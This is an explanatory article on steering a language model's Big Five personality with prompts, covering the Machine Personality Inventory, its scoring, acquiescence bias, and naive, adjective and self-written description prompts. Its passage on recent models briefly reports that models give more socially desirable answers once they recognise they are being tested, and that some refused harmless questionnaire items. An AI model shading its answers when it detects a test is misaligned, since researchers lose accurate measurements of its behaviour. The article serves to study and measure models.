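# Controlling a language model's personality with zero-shot prompts

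## Traits, prompts and how a model's personality is scored

Personality prompting means giving a large language model a chosen character through written instructions. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text by predicting what should come next, and its manner depends heavily on the text it is given. If "You are an outgoing person" appears before a user's request, the reply will often be more sociable. Developers have practical reasons to want this. *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an emergency service bot, which ought to be conscientious. The paper, presented in revised form at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, provides both a prompting method and a test of whether it worked.

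A model's prompt is all the text it receives before it replies. Chat services usually split the prompt into a system prompt, which comes from whoever runs the service and applies to the whole conversation, and the user's message, which follows it. A zero-shot prompt gives an instruction without worked examples, while a few-shot prompt adds some sample dialogues showing the desired behavior. For example, the system prompt in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) opens with a description of "an open person with a vivid imagination and a passion for the arts", then tells the model that it is in an interview and must answer with a single letter. The questions follow as user messages.

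Prompting takes place after training has finished. A deployed model has fixed weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, and many of the developers who build on such models cannot access them. They can still steer the model by prompt, which means changing the text it is given. When that text is removed, the model returns to its default profile, the trait scores it shows when nobody has requested a personality.

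Psychologists use "personality" to mean characteristic patterns of thinking, feeling and behaving. Jiang and colleagues apply the word only to behaviour because they consider a machine's thoughts and feelings hard to access, and they warn against concluding that a model is conscious because its answers are human-like. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, call it "synthetic" personality for the same reason. In this literature, a model's personality is a pattern in its output and implies nothing about inner experience.

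### The Big Five and the words for them

Researchers usually describe the target personality using the Big Five, the broad traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Jiang and colleagues explain each trait with a few everyday adjectives. The table lists some of these adjectives beside statements from a questionnaire by the psychologist John Johnson, which appears in full in his *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model* (2014).

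| Trait | Adjectives for the high end | Agreement suggests a high score | Agreement suggests a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, imaginative, artistic | Have a vivid imagination | Dislike changes |
| Conscientiousness | organized, reliable, thorough | Keep my promises | Waste my time |
| Extraversion | outgoing, talkative, energetic | Love large parties | Avoid crowds |
| Agreeableness | kind, forgiving, generous | Trust others | Insult people |
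| Neuroticism | anxious, tense, touchy | Worry about things | Remain calm under pressure |

Everyone falls somewhere along each dimension. Low extraversion is what most people call introversion. Low neuroticism is calmness, and some tests reverse this scale and call it "emotional stability". The "Big" in "Big Five" refers to breadth. John, Naumann and Soto (2008) explain in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* that each dimension summarises many narrower characteristics, so having five dimensions does not mean that people differ in only five ways.

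The five traits trace back to 1936, when Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched an unabridged English dictionary for words that distinguish one person's behaviour from another's and found almost 18,000. Raymond Cattell started with 4,500 of these and reduced them to 35 variables, because factor analysis, the statistical technique for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together, was impractical at the time with more. Later researchers reanalysed ratings on Cattell's variables and repeatedly found the same five groups. Cattell's selection of variables might have produced those groups, so Lewis Goldberg had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, and in 1990 he reported the same five factors.

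This work rests on the lexical hypothesis, which holds that the differences between people that matter most in social life end up encoded in ordinary language. In *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, Saucier and Goldberg make the stronger assumption that the most meaningful attributes tend to get a single word each. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, in which words like "talkative" and "anxious" appear alongside the things talkative and anxious people do and say. If ordinary words carry the main distinctions of personality, a prompt with a few well-chosen ones might be enough to produce the matching style.

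It is less clear whether language models have absorbed that structure. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) extracted similarities between 435 adjectives from language models and compared them with the ratings people give themselves and others. The largest three factors matched the human ones well, with congruence coefficients of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match), but neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly. *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits* (2025) grouped 2,818 trait adjectives by their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent meaning, and found mainly a negative dimension, with nothing much like five traits. That analysis used the adjectives without any social context, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results, although a second attempt with words from Reddit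 communities gave no clear support either. Neither paper tested prompts, but together they make it plausible that trait words can control a model's personality, and they give some reason to expect uneven results across the five traits.

### The Machine Personality Inventory

Testing whether a prompt changes a model's personality requires measuring that personality before and after. Jiang and colleagues built the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI) for this, mostly from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of questionnaire statements. The MPI has a 120-item version and a version with roughly 1,000 items. Each item is a statement in the second person, such as "You love large parties". The model rates how accurately the statement describes it on a five-option scale from A ("Very Accurate") to E ("Very Inaccurate"), with C as neutral.

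Every item belongs to one trait and has a key. Agreement with a positively keyed item counts towards the trait, so A scores 5, B scores 4, and so on down to 1 for E. For a negatively keyed item the order flips: A scores 1 and E scores 5. If a trait has n items, and x₁ to xₙ are the item scores after this reversal, the model's questionnaire score S for the trait is their average:

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

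The result lies between 1 and 5. Jiang and colleagues also report the standard deviation of the item scores, which measures how far they typically stray from that average:

σ = √( [(x₁ − S)² + (x₂ − S)² + … + (xₙ − S)²] / n )

They use σ to measure internal consistency, meaning how similarly a model answers different items about the same trait. A small σ means high consistency. An example with four extraversion items shows why both numbers matter.

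| Statement | Key | Varied answers | Score | "A" throughout | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You make friends easily | + | A | 5 | A | 5 |
| You love large parties | + | B | 4 | A | 5 |
| You prefer to be alone | − | D | 4 | A | 1 |
| You avoid crowds | − | E | 5 | A | 1 |
| **Average S** | | | **4.5** | | **3** |
| **Deviation σ** | | | **0.5** | | **2** |

The varied answers describe an extravert, who likes parties and doesn't avoid crowds. The all-A answers contradict each other, since they describe someone who loves large parties and makes friends easily but also avoids crowds and would rather be alone. Their average of 3 looks like moderation, and only the σ of 2, the largest possible on this scale, reveals the contradiction. A low σ isn't enough on its own, because answering C every time gives an average of 3 and a σ of 0, which is consistent but shows no tendency in either direction.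 Jiang and colleagues therefore look for a score well away from 3 with a small σ.

On the real test, the averages can mislead more than in this example because the two kinds of item are not equally common. Johnson's 120-item questionnaire has 24 items per trait, of which 18 are positively keyed for extraversion but only 7 for agreeableness. A respondent who always picks A therefore scores 4.00 on extraversion and 2.17 on agreeableness, and looks sociable but disagreeable, even without reading the questions. This happened with BART, a small early model. The scores and deviations that Jiang and colleagues report for it match those of an all-A respondent on all five traits, to within rounding.

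Johnson had left the keying unbalanced on purpose. He wanted each short scale to hang together as well as possible, and he had seen little convincing evidence that a habit of saying yes distorts personality tests. For people that was a defensible choice. For language models it looks much less so. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Their method takes the average agreement with the positive items, F, and with the negative items, R, before any reversal, and splits the answers into two parts:

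trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

The varied answers in the table have F = 4.5 and R = 1.5, which gives a trait of 4.5 and no bias. Answering A throughout gives F = R = 5, a trait of 3 and a bias of 2. Bias explained 9 to 16% of the variation between human respondents and 81 to 90% of the variation between models. Some models leaned towards agreement, others leaned towards disagreement, and five gave every item the same number. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had noticeably different profiles depending on which kind of item one counted. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that Dorner and colleagues found something similar on another test in 2023, when the three models they examined agreed with both statements and their opposites, by up to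 1.5 points on the scale.

Meyer and colleagues compared different models in their default state. Comparing one model with and without a personality prompt is narrower and safer, because the model and the test items stay the same. But a prompt that merely made the model agree with more statements would still raise its extraversion score on the 120-item test and lower its agreeableness score, and anyone looking only at the averages would mistake this for a change in personality.

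### The default profile of GPT-3.5 and its successors

Jiang and colleagues ran most of their prompting experiments on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 version of GPT-3.5. Its default scores on the 120-item MPI are the baseline for everything they report. They present these scores alongside human averages from the 619,150 people in Johnson's largest sample. To get those averages, they calculated a score and a σ for each person and then averaged across people.

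| Trait | GPT-3.5 score | GPT-3.5 σ | Human score | Human σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.50 | 1.76 | 3.44 | 1.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.83 | 1.52 | 3.60 | 0.99 |
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 1.53 | 3.41 | 1.03 |
| Agreeableness | 3.58 | 1.22 | 3.66 | 1.02 |
| Neuroticism | 3.12 | 1.69 | 2.80 | 1.03 |

The averages are fairly close, apart from extraversion, but the standard deviations (σ) are not. Jiang and colleagues write that GPT-3.5 reached "human-level internal consistency" on all five traits. Their own figures contradict this, because the model's σ ranges from 1.22 to 1.76, while the human values are all near 1.0. On the longer version of the test, the model's σ is still between 1.40 and 1.73. The description does fit Alpaca, a much smaller model in the same comparison, whose σ is between 0.87 and 1.08.

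GPT-3.5's item scores for openness average 3.50, with a σ of 1.76. The highest σ possible with that average is 1.94, and a σ of 1.76 is possible only if more than three quarters of the scores were ones or fives. A person who averages 3.50 has typically given many middling answers. GPT-3.5's default profile therefore resembles an average person's only after the scores are averaged, which weakens the claim that the model had a stable personality before anyone prompted it.

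The human scores come from people who found Johnson's website by themselves, took the test largely out of curiosity about their own results, and had an average age of 25. Johnson discarded around 72,000 records, some because they were duplicates or had missing answers and others because the answers were careless or inconsistent. Removing the careless and inconsistent answers should make the human σ look a little better, though hardly by enough to close the gap. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) objects to treating these averages as representative of how humans in general behave. It also reports that the MPI has low content validity, a measure of how relevant the items are to what one wants to measure. The MPI scores 0.29 for use with chatbots, and the usual minimum is 0.80. Johnson's list includes items that make little sense for a chatbot, such as "Leave a mess in my room" and "Go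 on binges".

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and its near-average profile is no longer typical of the models developers start from. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and six other instruments. The models generally scored higher than people on agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect (that questionnaire's name for openness), and their scores varied less. They overlapped much with the human range only on extraversion. Shao and colleagues attribute this pattern to the training that makes assistants helpful and safe. If a model already rates itself as highly agreeable, a prompt has little room to raise that score but a lot of room to lower it.

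Part of the favourable profile may come from the testing. Salecha and colleagues found in 2024 that models give more socially desirable answers as they are asked more questions, apparently because the series of items reveals that they are being tested. Shao and colleagues sent every item as a separate request, so earlier questions can't explain their result, although a model may recognise a test from a single item. In their study, 17.8% of the items on the Big Five questionnaire still had no usable answer after up to five attempts each, a case the MPI's scoring doesn't provide for. Some models refused or replied that the statement did not apply to an AI. Across all seven instruments, DeepSeek-V3.2 left 38% of items unanswered and the Claude models about 3%, so averages for different models can be based on quite different sets of questions.

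### Other questionnaires

Researchers also often use the IPIP-NEO and the Big Five Inventory (BFI). The IPIP-NEO draws on the same public item pool as the MPI. Its full form has 300 items, and Johnson's 120-item questionnaire is its short version. The BFI has 44 items and grew out of the lexical tradition, with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative". Its successor, the BFI-2, adds scores for narrower facets within each trait. *FATE-5* (2026) recommends combining several instruments and question formats, since a result on one questionnaire may not carry over to another. The evidence is mixed on whether any of these scores predicts what a model does outside a questionnaire.

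"Internal consistency" also means different things in different papers. Jiang and colleagues compute σ from a single run through the test. Serapio-García and colleagues administered the IPIP-NEO and the BFI 1,250 times with varied instructions and short invented biographies, then calculated Cronbach's alpha, a standard statistic that approaches 1 when items rise and fall together across respondents or, here, across runs. Consistency raises alpha but lowers σ, so the two are easy to misread. Yes-saying can also inflate alpha. On scales with few or no negatively keyed items, Meyer and colleagues obtained alphas of 0.85 to 0.96 from their models, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced scales, the agreement between items fell to about zero. The full IPIP-NEO is close to balanced, so agreeing with everything is considerably less likely to produce a high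 alpha on it.

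## Naming the trait and listing adjectives

The most direct way to ask a language model for a personality is to name the trait. Jiang and colleagues do this with a fixed sentence, "You are a/an X person", where X is "open", "conscientious", "extraversive", "agreeable" or "neurotic". This is their naive prompt. A keyword prompt replaces the name of the trait with several adjectives for people who have it. For extraversion, the two could read:

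- Naive prompt: "You are an extraversive person."
- Keyword prompt: "You are active, assertive, energetic, enthusiastic, outgoing, and talkative."

In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026), Nagao, Terao and colleagues gave the keyword prompt to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. They took the prompt's adjectives from Jiang and colleagues, who had taken them from a 1992 introduction to the Big Five by the psychologists Robert McCrae and Oliver John.

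### Why adjectives might work better

Jiang and colleagues expect adjectives from psychological research to be more specific than a trait name and easier for a model to understand. Trait names can mislead because several have everyday meanings that differ from their psychological ones. In ordinary English, an open person is usually frank or approachable, but a person high in openness is curious, imaginative and artistic, and may be secretive. An agreeable person is pleasant company or goes along with what others suggest, but the trait also includes forgiveness, generosity and sympathy. People often use "neurotic" as an insult, and hardly anyone uses "extraversive". Only "conscientious" means much the same to psychologists as to everyone else.

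The prompt "You are an open person" could describe a frank friend or an experimental painter, so a model could answer as either. Adding adjectives such as "artistic", "curious", "imaginative", "insightful" and "original" rules out most people who are merely frank. Each adjective is vague on its own ("insightful" could describe a therapist or a stock analyst), but far fewer characters fit all of them.

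This argument is probably weaker for large models than for small ones. A model trained on a lot of psychology text may associate "open" and "neurotic" with the Big Five, especially when a personality questionnaire follows. In that case, the list of adjectives adds less.

### Where the adjectives come from

Psychologists' adjective lists mostly come from the kind of factor analysis that produced the Big Five. The analysis gives each adjective a loading on each factor, a number similar to a correlation. An adjective is a good marker of extraversion if it loads strongly on that factor and only weakly on the other four. In 1992 Goldberg published a list of such markers, arranged in pairs of opposites.

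Serapio-García and colleagues later turned that list into prompts. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports that Serapio-García's team started with 70 markers and matched them to the 30 narrower facets that the IPIP-NEO measures. Where a facet had no adjectives, a trained psychometrician wrote new pairs, which brought the total to 104. For example, "thrifty" marks high conscientiousness and "extravagant" marks low conscientiousness.

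This procedure covers each trait thoroughly, but it also fits the adjectives to the questionnaire later used to score the result. If a prompt contains a near-synonym of a test item, a model can get a high score by matching words. The risk is greatest with the BFI, which has "talkative" in one of its items. The MPI's items describe behaviour, such as loving large parties, so the model has to make at least a small inference from "outgoing".

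The other option is to choose the words with an automatic search, which tries candidate words in a prompt, scores the model's answers and keeps the highest-scoring words. No psychologist has to judge which adjectives are suitable, but the choice then depends entirely on the model and the test used for scoring.

### The search baseline

Jiang and colleagues used such a search to create a second baseline alongside the naive prompt. It had four steps:

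1. They took candidate words for each trait from a 2016 paper by Peter Kwantes and colleagues on assessing personality from written text.
2. They scored the candidates on GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small open model, using the BFI-S, a Big Five questionnaire with only 15 items.
3. They kept the three most effective words for each trait.
4. They put these words into the prompt for GPT-3.5 and gave it the 120-item MPI.

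The researchers chose the small model and the short test for speed. The computation needed for a full search grows quickly with the number of candidates. Just 30 candidates can form 4,060 sets of three, and a full search would have to test every one.

The shortcut makes for a weak baseline. GPT-3.5 is about 65 times as large as GPT-Neo 2.7B and, unlike GPT-Neo, had been trained to follow instructions, so even a word that reliably affected GPT-Neo might have little effect on GPT-3.5. GPT-Neo's answers were also inconsistent before any words were added, with a default σ of 1.41 to 1.58 on the MPI. The BFI-S has three items per trait, so if a single answer flips from one end of the scale to the other, the trait score moves by 1.33 points. A word could win the search because of one such flip.

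The results of Jiang and colleagues also can't show whether a carefully chosen list of adjectives works better than the name of the trait. In their full method, the model writes a description from the psychologists' adjectives, and they don't score the keyword prompt separately.

### What GPT-3.5 scored

The table gives the score for the trait that each prompt targeted, with σ in brackets.

| Trait | No personality prompt | Naive prompt | Searched words |
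|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.50 (1.76) | 4.12 (1.13) | 4.08 (1.00) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.83 (1.52) | 4.96 (0.20) | 5.00 (0.00) |
| Extraversion | 4.00 (1.53) | 4.58 (1.15) | 4.54 (1.00) |
| Agreeableness | 3.58 (1.22) | 4.46 (0.87) | 4.50 (0.87) |
| Neuroticism | 3.12 (1.69) | 2.83 (1.62) | 2.75 (1.59) |

Prompting with the searched words gives almost the same scores as prompting with the trait name. With 24 items per trait, changing one answer by one step moves the average by 0.04. The two prompts differ by exactly that much on four of the traits, and by twice as much on neuroticism. The search therefore did not improve on the trait name, but because of how it was done, this result is little evidence about adjectives in general.

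Both prompts raised the first four traits and made the answers more consistent, but they lowered neuroticism instead of raising it. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was neurotic lowered its score by 0.29 compared with no personality prompt, and the searched words lowered it by 0.37. The σ for neuroticism barely changed, so the middling average still came from extreme answers in both directions.

The scores for the traits that the prompts did not target change how this result should be interpreted. Each row of the next table shows all five trait scores under one naive prompt.

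| Word in the naive prompt | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | **4.12** | 4.79 | 4.00 | 4.58 | 1.67 |
| conscientious | 3.92 | **4.96** | 3.46 | 4.62 | 1.50 |
| extraversive | 3.67 | 4.79 | **4.58** | 4.75 | 1.42 |
| agreeable | 3.67 | 4.92 | 3.58 | **4.46** | 1.62 |
| neurotic | 3.62 | 4.29 | 2.92 | 4.08 | **2.83** |
| (no prompt) | 3.50 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 3.58 | 3.12 |

Each of the four favourable words lowered neuroticism to between 1.42 and 1.67. With "neurotic", the score was more than a point higher, so the model responded to the word. The score without a prompt is a poor comparison, because almost any sentence of the form "You are a/an X person" seems to have moved GPT-3.5 towards a likeable, well-organised character, and "neurotic" had to counteract that. The prompt "You are a person" would have been a useful control.

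Two of the apparent successes look weaker in the same table. Conscientiousness was at least 4.79 under all four favourable words, so the word "conscientious" added little to its score of 4.96. Agreeableness was lower under "agreeable" than under "open", "conscientious" or "extraversive". The word "open" raised conscientiousness by 0.96 and openness by only 0.62, which would make sense if the model took the word in its everyday, generally complimentary sense. Only extraversion and neuroticism responded distinctly to their own names, while openness responded less clearly.

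### Tests since 2025

Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, repeated both baselines, but on Alpaca 7B, a small model from 2023, and with the 1,000-item MPI. The outcome was worse than for GPT-3.5:

| Trait | No personality prompt | Naive prompt | Searched words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.97 | 3.17 | 3.53 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.61 | 3.19 | 3.12 |
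| Extraversion | 3.89 | 2.85 | 3.03 |
| Agreeableness | 3.56 | 3.11 | 3.33 |
| Neuroticism | 3.01 | 2.83 | 2.69 |

Both prompts lowered every trait they were supposed to raise. The naive scores are all close to 3, with a smaller σ than the unprompted ones, which suggests that the model gave more middling answers and hardly responded to the trait. The searched words did better than the trait name on three traits and worse on two.

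These figures support only weak conclusions. Without a prompt, Alpaca had a σ of 1.41 to 1.65 here, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured about 1 for the same model on the shorter test, so something in the set-up probably differed. The long MPI also has faulty items; *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* notes that it contains the garbled statement "Areuse your friends" three times. A few bad items in a thousand can't explain a drop of a full point in extraversion, but they are a reason to prefer the 120-item version.

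Cho and Cheong suggest that neuroticism is hard to induce because safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety, anger and other negative states. Alpaca doesn't fit this explanation well, because its makers trained it on 52,000 examples of instruction-following without a separate stage of safety training. However, the examples came from a GPT-3.5 model, so Alpaca may have learned some of that model's behavior.

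Larger models follow adjective prompts much better. Fitz and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and three models from the Llama 3 and Llama 4 families with adjectives from the set of 104 pairs, then gave them the 300-item IPIP-NEO. They describe the effect as highly predictable, with scores moving towards 5 when the prompt asked for a high level of a trait, 3 for a medium level and 1 for a low level. The effect is far stronger than any in the GPT-3.5 table. This may be partly because the high and low prompts put "extremely" before every adjective, and partly because the adjectives overlap with the test.

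Results for plain trait instructions are less consistent. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) asked several models to simulate a high or low level of one trait and answer the BFI items for that trait. No model succeeded on all five traits. Claude 3 Haiku did well on openness and conscientiousness, while Mixtral, an open model, did well on agreeableness and neuroticism. So neuroticism is not the hardest trait for every model, and a prompt that works on one model may fail on another released around the same time.

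*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared kinds of prompt on open models. On the MPI, prompts with a descriptive paragraph or worked examples did better than a bare instruction. This fits the idea that more detail helps, although the longer prompts contained much more than a few adjectives. When the models had to write what they would do in a situation, even the strongest prompts worked poorly for neuroticism and agreeableness. Banayeeanzade and colleagues attribute this to training that makes assistants calm and agreeable from the start. Agreeableness scores that start near the top have little room to rise, but neuroticism scores have plenty, so the difficulty with neuroticism would have to be resistance to the request.

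GPT-5.2 showed no such resistance. Nagao and colleagues gave it the one-line adjective prompts and had it hold ten-turn conversations with another AI agent. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated the personality GPT-5.2 expressed from 1 to 5. When the prompt contained "anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying", all 60 of its casual English chats received the maximum score for neuroticism. GPT-5.2 is a heavily safety-trained commercial model, so safety training can't be a general barrier to neurotic-sounding text. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because GPT-3.5 was given only the trait name or three words found by a search and rated itself on a questionnaire, while GPT-5.2 was given six well-chosen adjectives and another model rated its conversations.

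None of these studies tests a trait name against a list of adjectives on the same recent model, and the 2022 work also lacks this comparison. The newer results show that a prompt made only of adjectives can be very effective on a capable model, but that its effect still varies widely between traits.

That variation is clear in the chat experiment. Nagao and colleagues also told GPT-5.2 in some conversations to express itself as emotionally or as rationally as possible, and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the adjectives and how much from the style instruction:

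| Trait | Share due to adjectives | Share due to style instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 73% | 6% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 64% |
| Extraversion | 33% | 20% |
| Agreeableness | 10% | 45% |
| Neuroticism | 73% | 7% |

A casual chat offers few chances to be organised or reliable, which may be why "efficient, organized, planful, reliable, responsible, and thorough" made so little difference. A developer who wants a chatbot to seem conscientious in conversation might do better by asking it to be rational than by listing these adjectives. The agreeableness figure is less certain than the others. When a second model, o3-mini, rated the same English conversations, its agreeableness scores correlated with Gemini's at only 0.50, compared with 0.90 for neuroticism.

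## Having the model write its own personality description

In Personality Prompting (P²), the full method that Jiang and colleagues propose, the model takes the list of adjectives and writes a short description of a person they fit. That description then serves as the prompt. This is a form of self-prompting, because the model writes the text that later steers it.

### From a trait to a finished prompt

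The procedure for raising a trait has five steps:

1. Choose the target trait, such as extraversion.
2. Write the naive prompt, which names the trait.
3. Replace the name with adjectives from psychological research to get the keyword prompt. (To lower a trait, use antonyms.)
4. Give the keyword prompt to the target model and ask for a few short sentences about a person with these traits. The result is the description prompt.
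5. Put the description before the context and the question that the model has to answer.

In the paper's extraversion example, the keyword prompt contains words such as "talkative", "outgoing" and "energetic". The model's description, as *The Artificial Personality Model* quotes it, then begins "You are a very friendly and outgoing person who loves to be around others." A finished prompt for one questionnaire item could look like this (only the first sentence comes from the paper, and the rest is an illustration):

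> You are a very friendly and outgoing person who loves to be around others ...

For Jiang and colleagues, the naive prompt, the keyword prompt, and the model-written description are successive drafts, and only the description goes in front of the question. *The Artificial Personality Model* instead lists all three as elements of one prompt.

Steps 4 and 5 are separate requests, so the model has no record of having written the description and receives it only as text about "you". A developer can therefore save the description, read it, edit it and reuse it for any number of questions. This takes one extra request per trait and makes each prompt somewhat longer. Jiang and colleagues did not search extensively for better phrasings, to avoid cherry-picking their results.

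### Why a description might work better

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for the last step. They expect several short sentences to induce a personality better than a single instruction. If one phrase in the description above has little effect, the others still steer the model toward extraversion, whereas "You are an extraversive person" gives it only one phrase to act on. They also argue that the description suits the model better than a prompt designed by a person, because it draws on the model's own knowledge of extraverts. The idea of building a prompt in stages comes partly from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

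Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments don't isolate either, and there are other explanations. A description is longer than a naive prompt, so the personality makes up more of the text that the model receives. It also mentions concrete behaviour, such as preferring to spend an evening in company, which leaves the model less to infer than if it were told only that it is extraversive.

The most worrying possibility is that the description raises the score by matching the wording of the test, as some adjective lists do. "Loves to be around others" is close to the MPI item "You love large parties" and nearly the opposite of "You prefer to be alone". A model whose training data included the public item pool may well write descriptions that sound like questionnaire statements.

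Developers have practical reasons to care which explanation is right. If describing concrete behaviour is enough, a person can write one good description and use it with any model. If the model's own wording matters, every new model needs a new description. If the high scores came from matching the test items, they might not carry over to ordinary conversation.

### Questionnaire scores

The table compares GPT-3.5's scores on the 120-item MPI when prompted with P² and when prompted with the trait name alone. Each score is for the targeted trait, with σ in brackets.

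| Trait | Naive prompt | P² | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.12 (1.13) | 4.54 (0.76) | +0.42 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.96 (0.20) | 4.92 (0.28) | −0.04 |
| Extraversion | 4.58 (1.15) | 4.58 (0.76) | 0.00 |
| Agreeableness | 4.46 (0.87) | 5.00 (0.00) | +0.54 |
| Neuroticism | 2.83 (1.62) | 3.75 (1.42) | +0.92 |

The benefit is limited to openness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Conscientiousness scores had almost no room to rise. Extraversion scores had room, but their average did not change, and the answers only became more consistent. This counts somewhat against the matching explanation, because the published extraversion description is so close to the test items that one would expect matching to help.

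Agreeableness is the clearest result. Of its 24 items, 17 are negatively keyed, so a perfect 5.00 means that GPT-3.5 chose "Very Inaccurate" for all 17 and "Very Accurate" for the other seven. A general tendency to agree or disagree with every item could not produce this score.

Neuroticism shows the largest gain, and P² was the only one of the three methods to raise it above the unprompted score of 3.12. But some of the gain may come from a greater readiness to agree with statements. Most of the neuroticism items are positively keyed, and a respondent who picks A every time scores 3.83, slightly more than P² achieved. GPT-3.5 can't have picked A every time, because its σ would then have been 1.82 instead of 1.42. Splitting the answers into trait and bias, as Meyer and colleagues do, would show how much of the gain comes from agreeing.

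In the first version of the paper, from 2022, the advantage was broader. Jiang and colleagues then called the method "chain prompting" and ran it on an older GPT-3 model, where the description beat the trait name on all five traits:

| Trait | Naive prompt | Description | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.62 | 3.92 | +0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.08 | 4.71 | +0.63 |
| Extraversion | 4.08 | 4.42 | +0.34 |
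| Agreeableness | 3.92 | 4.21 | +0.29 |
| Neuroticism | 2.42 | 2.95 | +0.53 |

From the older model to the newer one, the score for the bare word "conscientious" rose from 4.08 to 4.96, and the score for "extraversive" rose from 4.08 to 4.58. The description also scored slightly higher on the newer model, but the trait name alone now matched it. It seems that a description is most useful when a model responds weakly to the trait's name, and that this happens less often as models improve.

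### The vignette study

A questionnaire only shows how a model rates itself. Jiang and colleagues therefore also ran a vignette test, in which GPT-3.5 wrote what it would feel and do in a described situation and people judged the result. There was one situation for each trait, all taken from the 2016 paper by Kwantes and colleagues:

- **Openness:** You have won a trip to anywhere in the world, with $5,000 to spend. Where do you go, and why?
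- **Conscientiousness:** You are working alone late at the office and notice a strange smell and a haze in the corridor.
- **Extraversion:** You arrive at a party where you hardly know anyone, and the friend who invited you is late.
- **Agreeableness:** Your housemate has painted your room without asking, to use up leftover paint.
- **Neuroticism:** You have asked an email friend a personal question, and the reply is taking unusually long.

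For each situation GPT-3.5 wrote one text with the trait induced positively, one with it induced negatively and one with no personality prompt. The participants compared the induced texts with the neutral one and chose whether they showed more or less of the trait. There were 100 participants, of whom 50 judged texts produced with P² and 50 judged texts produced with the searched words. The success rate is the share who recognised the intended direction. These are the rates for positive induction:

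| Trait | Searched words | P² | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.63 | 0.77 | +0.14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.70 | 0.73 | +0.03 |
| Extraversion | 0.82 | 0.90 | +0.08 |
| Agreeableness | 0.92 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| Neuroticism | 0.58 | 0.68 | +0.10 |

Someone guessing between "more" and "less" would be right about half the time, so most readers did see the intended trait in the P² texts. Whether P² works better than the searched words is much less certain. The largest gap is for openness, and the usual test for comparing two proportions gives

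p = (0.77 + 0.63) / 2 = 0.70

SE = √( 0.70 × 0.30 × (1/50 + 1/50) ) ≈ 0.092

z = 0.14 / 0.092 ≈ 1.5

Here p is the average success rate and SE is the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two groups of 50. Researchers conventionally require a z of at least 1.96. If the two openness texts were equally convincing, a gap at least this large would turn up about 13% of the time. The evidence of a difference is even weaker for the other four traits.

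The number of raters is also a little uncertain. With exactly 50 raters, every success rate would be a multiple of 0.02, but several are not. All ten rates are consistent with 60 raters, which would raise z only to about 1.6.

The bigger problem is that each condition contains only one text, and recruiting more raters would not fix that. A language model usually writes something different each time it runs, even with the same prompt. Fifty readers can establish quite precisely how open one text sounds, but not how open the next one will sound.

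Some algebra makes the point exact. Suppose that different texts from the same method would convince different shares of readers, and that these shares vary around an average p with a standard deviation of τ. If k texts are each judged by n different readers, the variance of the measured success rate is

τ² / k + (p(1 − p) − τ²) / (kn)

Adding readers shrinks only the second term. With one text, k is 1 and the first term stays at τ². If τ were 0.15 (an invented but plausible figure), the standard error of the openness difference would be 0.23 instead of 0.092, and z would drop to 0.6. Fifty texts with one reader each would need no more judgements, and the standard error would be about 0.092, including the variation between texts.

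The published texts also show how readers may have recognised the traits. The positive extraversion text contains the phrase "my outgoing personality", which nearly names the trait. The positive openness text is full of eagerness to explore and try new foods, but it never names a destination, although the question asks for one. Readers could succeed by noticing vocabulary from the prompt, even if the model never made a choice that only an open person would make.

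### Tests on other models

Two studies tested P² on Alpaca 7B, with conflicting results. Jiang and colleagues used the 120-item MPI and found that the descriptions raised all five target traits above the default profile. Agreeableness, for instance, rose from 3.50 to 4.29. The answers also became less consistent, with σ for neuroticism rising from 0.88 to 1.85. Cho and Cheong used the 1,000-item version and found that P² worked better than the trait name alone for every trait except neuroticism, but raised only agreeableness above its default score.

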